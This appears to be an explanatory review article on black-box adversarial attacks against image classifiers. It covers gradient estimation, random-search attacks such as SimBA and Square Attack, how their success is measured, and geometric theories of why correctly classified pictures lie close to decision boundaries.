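# Black-box adversarial attacks by random search: why simple queries can fool high-dimensional classifiers

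## What is a black-box attack, and how is its success measured?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "bagel" or "grand piano". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed so slightly that its true label stays the same, yet the classifier mislabels it. In a black-box attack, the attacker looks for such a picture without seeing the classifier's inner workings. The attacker submits a picture and uses the output to choose the next one. Each submission is called a query. Some black-box attacks use random search, in which the attacker tries small random changes and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The two best-known random-search attacks, SimBA and Square Attack, date from 2019.

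### Pictures as points, and the boundary between labels

An image classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a point x in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A change to the picture, called a perturbation, is also a vector, written δ, and it moves the point from x to x + δ.

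For each point, a neural network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Most of the experiments below use ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, so the network computes 1,000 logits z_1 to z_1000. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

score of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000))

These are the confidence scores that many services return. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. Somewhere between a point labeled "bagel" and a point labeled "pretzel", the two scores tie. The decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes.

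The margin tells an attacker which side of the boundary a picture is on. Writing f_k(x) for the score of class k and y for the correct class,

margin(x) = f_y(x) − (the highest f_k(x) among all other classes k)

If the correct class scores 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20, the margin is 0.50. A negative margin means the classifier is wrong. The sign is the same for softmax scores, their logarithms and the logits, but the choice can matter in practice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used logarithms in *ZOO* because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its confidence on one class, making that class's score much larger than the others.

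An attacker also has to keep δ small, and there are two common ways to measure its size. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Shifting all 150,528 numbers by 0.05 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.05 but an ℓ2 norm of about 19.4, while changing one number from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 on both measures. For ImageNet, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) sets the limit at 0.05 in ℓ∞ or 5 in ℓ2. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.05 is about 13 levels, and an ℓ2 norm of 5, spread evenly, is about 3 levels per number. These limits are a rough substitute for a human judgement that the true label still applies. Chen and colleagues called the best measure of similarity between two pictures an open question.

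The gradient of the margin is a vector of 150,528 rates, one for each input number. Each rate is how fast the margin rises or falls when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it fastest.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights, so he can compute the exact gradient by backpropagation and use it to choose how to change a picture. An attacker with black-box access can't do this. In a score-based attack, he sees the network's confidence scores for each picture he submits. In a label-only attack, also called "decision-based", he sees only the predicted label, which most small changes to the picture don't alter.

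Real services have offered various mixtures of these. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives three examples from that time. Clarifai's detector for indecent images returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only some of the top classes, and the scores did not add up to one. Google Photos attached labels with no scores. Queries also cost money. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400.

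Another kind of black-box attack needs few or no queries. The attacker builds an adversarial example against a similar network of their own and hopes that it also fools the target. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, classes these as transfer-based attacks, separate from query-based attacks such as random search.

### The attack as a constrained problem

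A score-based attacker faces an optimisation problem:

minimise margin(x + δ), subject to: norm of δ ≤ ε; every number in x + δ between 0 and 1; number of queries ≤ B

Here ε is the perturbation limit and B is the query budget. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner et al., 2019), which introduced SimBA, includes the budget in the problem in the same way, but minimises the probability of the correct class instead of the margin. The attacker does not need to find the true minimum and stops as soon as the margin drops below zero.

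That describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, so he takes the highest score among the other classes, subtracts the score of t, and tries to minimise the result. He succeeds when the result falls below zero, which means that t has the highest score.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

Early score-based attackers tried to recover the gradient that they could not compute. Chen and colleagues used the textbook finite-difference formula. For input number i,

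rate of change ≈ ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

where f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, e_i is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and h is a tiny step, 0.0001 in their experiments. In words: nudge one number up, query, nudge it down, query, and divide the difference by the distance between the two points.

This takes two queries per input number. Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, takes pictures of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers, so a single full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and following a gradient downhill can take hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient for only 128 randomly chosen numbers in each round, then updated those numbers. They also searched over a coarse 32 × 32 × 3 perturbation, which they then enlarged to the size of the picture. Within 1,500 rounds they fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images,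 without specifying which wrong label it should give. At two queries per estimate, the full 1,500 rounds take 384,000 queries for one picture.

Ilyas and colleagues brought the cost down by probing all the input numbers at once. They drew a random vector u, each entry from a normal distribution, and queried x + σu and x − σu for a small σ. The difference between the two results shows how steeply the score changes along u. After n such pairs, the estimate is

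gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × the sum over all pairs of ( f(x + σu) − f(x − σu) ) · u

The sum weights each direction by its slope, so on average it points along the gradient. The attacker then moves each input number by a fixed amount according to the sign of the estimated gradient, clips the result to the perturbation limit, and repeats the process. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images with a median of 11,550 queries. They reported that their method needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation methods. The median rose to 49,624 when the attacker could see only the top class and its score, and to 2.7 million when the attacker could see only the top label.

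The number of queries needed for an accurate gradient estimate still grows with dimension. Suppose the score is close to linear near x, and the attacker uses n pairs of queries in d dimensions, with n much smaller than d. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is then roughly √(n/d). For 50 pairs and 268,203 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.014, so the estimate is within one degree of perpendicular to the true gradient. A small step based on this estimate still lowers the score, but only slightly. To keep the same accuracy in twice as many dimensions, the attacker needs twice as many queries.

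Engineers knew about this difficulty long before neural networks could classify photographs. In *Adaptive Computing Techniques*, a report for NASA, Schmitt (1969) noted that people often said the number of evaluations a gradient method needs grows linearly with the number of dimensions n, but that this counted only one measurement of the gradient. He estimated that finding the minimum of even a quadratic function takes about n such measurements, and therefore at least (n + 1)² evaluations.

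### Random search

Random search does without the gradient. Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, proposed the idea for tuning systems with many parameters, and described a device to carry it out. He studied its convergence in a paper of 1963, the one that attack researchers usually credit. In its basic form, applied to a picture, the method goes like this:

1. Draw a random change u of a fixed size.
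2. Query the classifier at x + δ + u.
3. If the margin has fallen, add u to δ. If not, throw u away.
4. Repeat until the margin is below zero or the queries run out.

In random search, each query tests a proposed change to the image, and the attacker only needs to know whether the change lowered the margin. An attacker who estimates gradients must use a batch of queries to estimate the gradient before changing the image. Random search also keeps each accepted change and builds the next one on it, unlike an attack that repeatedly adds random noise to the original image.

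Researchers already disagreed half a century ago about whether random search is efficient in many dimensions. In *Adaptive step size random search*, Schumer and Steiglitz (1968) adjusted the size of the random step during the search and reported that their method beat others once the number of dimensions was high enough. In *An evaluation of adaptive step-size random search*, White and Day (1971) repeated the experiments on a quadratic function and compared the method with the Fletcher–Powell technique, a refined gradient method. The number of evaluations grew linearly with dimension for both methods, but Fletcher–Powell performed better.

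Random search does not, in general, escape the difficulty of searching in many dimensions, and 150,528 is a lot of dimensions. But an attacker only has to cross a decision boundary, whereas Rastrigin's successors were trying to find a minimum. Guo and colleagues based SimBA on the idea that if the boundary is close, the attacker doesn't have to choose a direction towards it very carefully.

### Measuring success, and misreading the measurements

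Researchers judge an attack by its success rate, the number of queries it uses, and the size of its perturbation. The success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors within its perturbation limit and query budget. Counting inputs that the classifier got wrong from the start would inflate this rate. Defenders report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after the strongest attack tried within a given perturbation size.

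Success rate, number of queries and perturbation size each mean little alone. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker can save queries by giving up on difficult images or by allowing a larger perturbation. Their comparison includes two label-only attacks with a success rate of 100%. Both start with a perturbation large enough to fool the classifier and then shrink it, so they can fail only if there is a limit on the final size.

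Average query counts are harder to interpret, because researchers usually compute them over successful attacks only. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack on Inception v3 with SimBA-DCT, a version of SimBA that uses smooth wave patterns. SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. Many of the additional images on which Square Attack succeeded were hard, which raised its average. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

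The same thing happens with defences, and the effect can be much larger. In *Mitigating Black-box Score-based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that alters the scores a classifier returns. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it cut the success rate of the ℓ2 version of Square Attack from 87.76% to 4.15%. The average number of queries also fell, from 466 to 21, because only the easiest pictures were left among the successes. Without the success rate, that drop would make the attack look about twenty times more efficient under the defence.

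A rough correction is to count each failure as using the whole query budget. The last column below applies this correction, which reverses both comparisons.

| Attack and target | Query budget | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures counted at full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT, Inception v3 | 10,000 | 64.5% | 651 | about 3,970 |
| Square Attack, Inception v3 | 10,000 | 92.9% | 1,100 | about 1,730 |
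| Square Attack, CIFAR-10, no defence | 1,000 | 87.76% | 466 | about 530 |
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10, altered scores | 1,000 | 4.15% | 21 | about 960 |

The corrected figures depend on the budget, so they can't be used to compare the top half of the table with the bottom half. A curve of success rate against number of queries avoids this problem, and many papers now include one.

Even among successful attacks, the mean and median numbers of queries can differ widely. Guo and colleagues reported a mean of 1,665 queries and a median of 944 for SimBA on ImageNet, and a mean of 1,283 and a median of 582 for SimBA-DCT. The difference was more extreme for Andriushchenko and colleagues' ℓ∞ attack on the VGG-16-BN network, which had a mean of 31 queries and a median of 1. That attack begins with a pattern of stripes, which was enough to fool the network for at least half of the pictures. The mean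 is higher than the median because a minority of pictures need many more queries than the rest. Zheng and colleagues found, across many query-based attacks, that the pictures needing the most queries lie far from the decision boundary.

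## Why do correctly classified inputs lie so close to a decision boundary?

A picture's minimal distance, r*, is the ℓ2 length of the shortest perturbation that moves it across a decision boundary. For ordinary networks, r* is tiny. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to sort food photographs of 400 × 400 pixels into 30 classes. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would change each correct label. For 90% of the photographs, an ℓ2 length of about 0.91 was enough, whereas opposite corners of the cube that contains all such pictures are 693 apart. Spread evenly over the 480,000 numbers that make up a picture, a perturbation of that length changes each number by about a third of one brightness level, on a scale of 256 levels.

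Adversarial examples also tend to lie close to a boundary, for the simpler reason that most attacks stop as soon as the label changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead moved every input number by a fixed amount without checking whether the label had changed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks got 89.4% of the resulting pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong label. When they kept moving a picture in the same direction, the wrong label held over a wide range of distances. The errors therefore extend well beyond a thin layer along the boundary.

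### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Suppose the margin is exactly linear, w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each input number. A perturbation δ then changes the margin by w·δ. If the attacker may change each number by at most ε, the best choice is to move every number by ε against the sign of its weight. The margin then falls by

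ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is, but its effect grows in proportion to n. (With random signs, most of the changes would cancel out.)

For example, suppose a linear margin equals 5 logits and every weight has size 0.01. A grey digit of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 numbers, so the attacker must change each by 5 / (0.01 × 784) = 0.64, which would badly distort the picture. For a colour picture with 150,528 numbers, the attacker needs to change each by only 0.0033, which is less than one brightness level. The Euclidean distance to the boundary, r*, is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector w, so it is 17.9 for the digit and 1.3 for the colour picture.

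This example keeps the weights and the margin the same as the picture grows, but training may not, so the argument depends on experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues first trained logistic regression, which is truly linear, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after they moved each pixel value by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, although people can still read such digits. For deep networks they replaced w with the gradient of the training loss, which gives the "fast gradient sign method". A network trained on CIFAR-10 got 87.15% of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 96.6%. They also tested a radial basis function network, whose confidence fades as the input moves away from a stored template. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. This fits their explanation, since this kind of network is far from linear.

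Many deep networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found in tests that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the adversarial direction crosses more regions over the same distance than a random direction does. This rules out the strictest form of the linear explanation, in which both pictures share a region. The network could still be approximately linear between them, because the number of regions crossed doesn't show how much the slope changes from one to the next. Another difficulty, raised by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), is that attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time work better than a single large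 step. The extra steps would gain nothing if the network were linear over the whole distance.

The linear argument explains how imperceptible changes can have a large total effect. It doesn't explain why training produces gradients that are so large compared with the margin, or show whether a better classifier could avoid them.

### Concentration of measure

Other explanations would apply to any classifier, however it was trained. They rest on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills a fair share of the space.

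A sphere is the easiest case. A point on the unit sphere in n dimensions has n coordinates whose squares add up to one, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of any equator. If one hemisphere is red, the points that are red or within 0.1 of red make up 55% of the sphere in three dimensions and at least 99.6% in 1,001 dimensions. An isoperimetric inequality shows that, among all sets that cover half of the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when extended by a fixed distance. These percentages would therefore be at least as high if the red half had any other shape.

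Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to the set of points that a classifier gets wrong. Their data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere a point was on. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. They then used gradients to search for errors, moving only along the sphere so that the true label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

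They also proved a limit. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top share μ of a normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making the classifier a hundred thousand times more accurate only slightly more than doubles the distance.

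A simpler network in the same experiments shows how such high accuracy can coexist with nearby errors. It multiplies each squared coordinate by a coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients fall within a certain range. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients fell outside that range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. On a typical point, the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, but an attacker can look for a point where they don't. With an unlimited supply of training points, the same network learned a perfect solution with no adversarial examples.

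Gilmer's limit needs some errors to start from. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, removed that condition by considering the distance to any other label. They assumed that a generator turns a list of d random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, into a picture. They also assumed that the generator is smooth, so that moving the list by a distance t moves the picture by at most L × t. If no class accounts for more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier the share of pictures within η of a boundary is at least

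1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²)

At η = 2L this is 83%. A typical picture has a length of about √d on the same scale, so if L is much smaller than √d, a relatively small perturbation is enough. The theorem also applies to human vision. If people do withstand small perturbations, a smooth generator with a very large d cannot be a correct model of natural pictures, as Fawzi and colleagues point out.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, did without a generator and worked directly in the cube of all pictures, where every number lies between 0 and 1. Their result needs one property of the data, the peak density U of a class. If a class spread its pictures evenly over the whole cube, its density would be 1 everywhere, and U = 1 is the smallest possible value. The more tightly a class packs its pictures, the larger U is. Suppose also that the classifier assigns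 this class to no more than half of the cube. Then a random picture from the class is either already wrong or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a boundary, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(Shafahi and colleagues printed −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it from the proof.)

The proof takes three steps:

1. All the points with a different label fill at least half of the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, the points more than ε away from them have a total volume of at most exp(−πε²) / (2πε).
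2. A picture is safe only if it lies in that leftover volume.
3. The class has a density of at most U anywhere, so it can have at most U times that volume of its probability there.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the leftover is 0.0432 / 6.283 = 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of the class is misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a boundary. The number of dimensions, n, does not appear in the formula, but the diagonal of the cube is √n, which is 388 for a 224 × 224 color image. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over such an image changes each color value by about two thirds of a brightness level.

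### Do real pictures meet the assumptions?

The theorems are correct, but they explain the behaviour of real classifiers only if real pictures are distributed as the theorems assume. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST. They looked for a region that holds about 1% of the digits but lies as far as possible from the rest, and found one at an average distance of 6.59. A classifier could in principle make all its errors in that region. The ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average, about a fifth of the distance that the geometry of the digits would allow.

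*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this check into a general method. The researchers fixed an error rate and a perturbation limit, then searched for a region that holds that share of the data and has as few other pictures as possible within the limit. They built the regions from boxes for ℓ∞ limits and from balls for ℓ2 limits. They proved that their estimate of concentration approaches the true value as the number of pictures and shapes grows. They found that the best robustly trained networks did much worse than the data required in most tests, and concluded that concentration of measure could not be the only cause of the networks' vulnerability.

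Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among simpler regions, each consisting of everything on one side of a flat cut. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, earlier estimates had shown that the data permit a robust accuracy of about 82%. The simpler search raised this to more than 93%. One of the strongest networks in the 2026 study by Salvatore and colleagues reached 71% at the same limit. The 93% figure means that the spread of the data doesn't rule out such a classifier, though it doesn't show how to train one.

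Fawzi and colleagues found an even larger gap when they tested their own theorem with a generator they had trained on CIFAR-10, with d = 100. The theorem guaranteed that a perturbation 10% as long as a typical picture could push a quarter of the pictures across a decision boundary. For an ordinary network, 0.02% was enough, and for a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked pictures), 0.2% was enough. They think their estimate of the generator's smoothness was too cautious, so the true limit may be tighter, but it would have to be 50 times tighter to account for even the more robust network.

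Whether the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is informative depends on U. Suppose a class's pictures are spread evenly over a region in which each number covers only half of its range. The class then fills 1/2ⁿ of the cube, so U = 2ⁿ. With 150,528 numbers, the bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 182, nearly half the diagonal of the cube. Below zero it gives no information, since every probability is at least zero.

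Shafahi and colleagues used this to argue that dimension is not the real cause. They considered enlarging every MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the side of the picture doubles the ℓ2 length of any perturbation enlarged in the same way. They proved that the smallest perturbation that can fool all classifiers doubles too, because U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. In practice, ordinary networks trained on the enlarged digits were easier to fool, which they attributed to a weakness of the training. They also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have almost as many pixel values (3,072 against 3,136). The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the greater variety of the pictures, which makes U smaller.

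Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked when a robust classifier can exist. In Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' description of the result, a class is "localised" if nearly all its pictures fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions n, as exp(−a·n) for some positive a. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

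Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real classes are localised. They fitted a box around the pictures of each class, aligned with the directions in which those pictures vary, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

so that exp(−λ) is the average side of the box (the geometric mean). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The average side therefore shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. A class that fits into such a box has a U of at least exp(λn), and the bound then gives no information unless the mean squared error of the perturbation is above roughly λ/π. At 32 × 32 pixels that is 0.25. The attacks in the same study needed less than 0.001.

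The estimates at higher resolution are less reliable. A box in 27,648 dimensions has zero volume unless there are more pictures than dimensions, so for each kind of seed the researchers made 30,000 pictures by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering 300 originals. With only slightly more pictures than dimensions, the box is inevitably thin in some directions. But even the estimate for 32 × 32 pixels, where pictures outnumber dimensions ten to one, puts the bound far out of reach.

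### What happens as resolution rises

Dimension might still matter in practice even if the theorems don't apply. Researchers had usually compared MNIST with ImageNet, which differ in much more than resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Their three collections were VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of seed; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to trace to one of ten generators.

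For each collection and size, they trained four network designs in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoising step. They attacked each of the resulting 192 networks with exact gradients, stopped at the first wrong label, and recorded the mean squared error that was enough to change the label of 90% of the correctly classified pictures. One design, based on the CLIP image encoder, first resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, so it is a poorer test of the effect of dimension than the other three.

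The table shows the most robust network at each size. The mean squared errors come from the study, and the ℓ2 lengths of the perturbations are calculated from them as √(n × mean squared error).

| Pictures | Needed for 90% success | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | mean squared error, millionths | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| VegSeed | ℓ2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
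| Food-30 | mean squared error, millionths | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| Food-30 | ℓ2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | mean squared error, millionths | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 |
| ResynthDB | ℓ2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The mean squared error fell from the smallest images to the largest by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension rises, and they report the same trend for attacks meant to produce a chosen label.

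"Easier" here means a smaller change per pixel value. On Food-30, the most robust network at every size was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. As the pictures grew, the typical change per pixel value fell from 4.5 brightness levels to 1.9, but the total length of the perturbation rose from 2.0 to 5.2. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 limit of 5, as in the ImageNet tests of Square Attack, would therefore find the larger pictures harder to attack. The length rose for all 16 kinds of network on Food-30. On ResynthDB, it fell for seven of the 16, all versions of MobileNet or ResNet-50. For a MobileNet with adversarial training, it fell from 0.93 to 0.32, so in that case the boundary did move closer.

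These results can be compared with the enlarged digits of Shafahi and colleagues. If higher resolution made no difference, the mean squared error would stay constant and the length of r* would grow in proportion to the side of the picture, by a factor of 6.25 from 64 to 400 pixels. On Food-30 it grew by a factor of 2.6, so r* tends to grow with resolution, but much more slowly than the side of the picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this is due to geometry, the pictures or the design of the networks.

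### The sets that networks assign to a class

Real pictures of a class fill almost none of the cube, but a classifier has to label every point in it, and training pictures provide little information about most of those points. Goodfellow and colleagues observed one consequence in 2014, when they fed 10,000 pictures of pure noise to a network trained on digits. For 98% of them, the network gave some digit a confidence above 50%.

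Salvatore and colleagues built a new explanation around such inputs in March 2026. For each class, they considered the set of all inputs to which a network gives that class a score above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the score passed 0.9. To measure how many dimensions the samples spread over, they used the participation ratio,

(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_D)² / (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_D²)

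where D is the number of input dimensions and v₁ to v_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, a standard network's set had a ratio of about 3,060, while real pictures of one class had a ratio of about 10. On ImageNet, the ratios were over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for real pictures. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment". They propose that the set for each class spreads so widely through the cube that every picture, whatever it depicts, is close to that set.

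They worked this out for a simple case, in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a typical radius R, placed at random. The average squared distance from a random point of the cube to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance, because 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In a simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

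Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have sets that were lower in dimension and further from random noise. The squared distance from noise ranged from almost zero to about 600. Distances from real pictures followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had an average ratio of about 250, far above that of real pictures. In a few of their classes the ratio was lower, between 80 and 140 for one network, and the samples were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. Almost all the other samples looked like noise.

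The correlation is clear, but it is weaker evidence about causes, because adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images and could reduce the dimension of these sets as a side effect. The ellipsoid also does not adequately explain real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74.

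The sampling method is also a problem because every sample starts as random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a standard network gives a score above 0.9 after a tiny step from almost any noise, the samples remain almost pure noise, and their participation ratio must be near the maximum. The high dimension and the short distance would then measure the same thing, so neither could explain the other. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension of these sets. A more direct test would be to train a network to do that and check whether r* grows.

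## Why do many random steps succeed where one burst of noise fails?

Networks that a tiny, well-chosen perturbation can fool usually tolerate much larger random noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested this on two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. A gradient-based attack found adversarial examples for 94% of the pictures on ResNet-50 and 97% on VGG-19. For each of these pictures, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as large as the adversarial one. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for only 2.5% of the pictures on ResNet-50 and 1.4% on VGG-19.

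A burst of noise goes in a single random direction. Random search also adds random changes, but it builds its direction from hundreds of small steps and checks each one, so it fools the same kinds of network with small perturbations.

### Almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient

Suppose the margin is linear near a picture, so the decision boundary is flat. The shortest path to the boundary then runs opposite to the gradient and has length r*. A step in another direction brings the picture closer to the boundary by the step's length times the cosine of the angle between the step and that path. At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so the attacker must move the picture twice as far to reach the boundary.

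In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√d in size, because it is the coordinate, along the gradient, of a random point on the unit sphere. In 150,528 dimensions that is 0.0026, so the direction is about 0.15° from perpendicular to the gradient. In three dimensions, half of all directions are more than 30° from perpendicular.

*On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) shows that as d grows, the difference between the angle and 90°, in radians, multiplied by √d, approaches a standard normal distribution. This result goes back to Borel.

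Trying many random directions separately barely helps. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) worked out how extreme the angles become among many random vectors. Under the normal approximation, the best of a million random directions in 150,528 dimensions is still only about 0.7° from perpendicular to the gradient. If r* is 0.2, an attacker who tried a million separate bursts of noise would still need each to have a length of about 16.

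The attacker must travel r* divided by the cosine, typically about √d × r*, to reach a flat boundary along one random direction. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved this scaling for linear classifiers. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. The images were on average 0.08 from the boundary, but random noise could reach a length of 0.97, about 12 times as far, before it changed more than 1% of the labels. The normal approximation gives the same ratio, because a digit has 784 pixels, the top 1% of a normal distribution starts at 2.33 standard deviations, and √784 / 2.33 = 12.0.

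### From one random direction to a random subspace

Most classifiers are not linear, and an attacker is not restricted to a single direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, dealt with both points. They considered a random subspace, meaning all the combinations of m random directions, and asked how far the boundary is if the attacker may use only perturbations from that subspace but can choose the best one. With high probability, the answer is about

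√(d/m) × r*

With m = 1 this gives √d × r*, the distance along one random direction, and with m = d it gives r*, because the attacker can move in any direction. In the linear case, the attacker can use only the part of the gradient that lies within the subspace, and that part is about √(m/d) as long as the whole gradient. The slope falls by this factor, so the distance rises by its inverse. The result is close to exact for m of 250 or more. The distance varies more for a single direction, and half of all directions need more than 1.5 times √d × r*.

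An attacker can search a small subspace and still find a small perturbation, because the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier grows with the square root of d/m. If m = 0.01d, the attacker gives up 99% of the dimensions, but the smallest perturbation grows only by a factor of 10. For an image with 150,528 values and an r* of 0.2, it grows to 2.

For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem requires the boundary to be nearly flat. The researchers defined its curvature κ by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides. At the most sharply bent point, κ is one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits. The condition is roughly

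κ × r* ≤ 0.2 × m/d

for the boundary with each nearby class. (The exact version divides the right-hand side by a constant that is close to 1 when m is large.) For m = 0.01d, the radius must be at least 500 times r*. For a single direction in 150,528 dimensions it must be more than 750,000 times r*, which means at least 150,000 when r* is 0.2. The cube of all pictures is only 388 from corner to opposite corner, so in that case the theorem in effect assumes a flat boundary.

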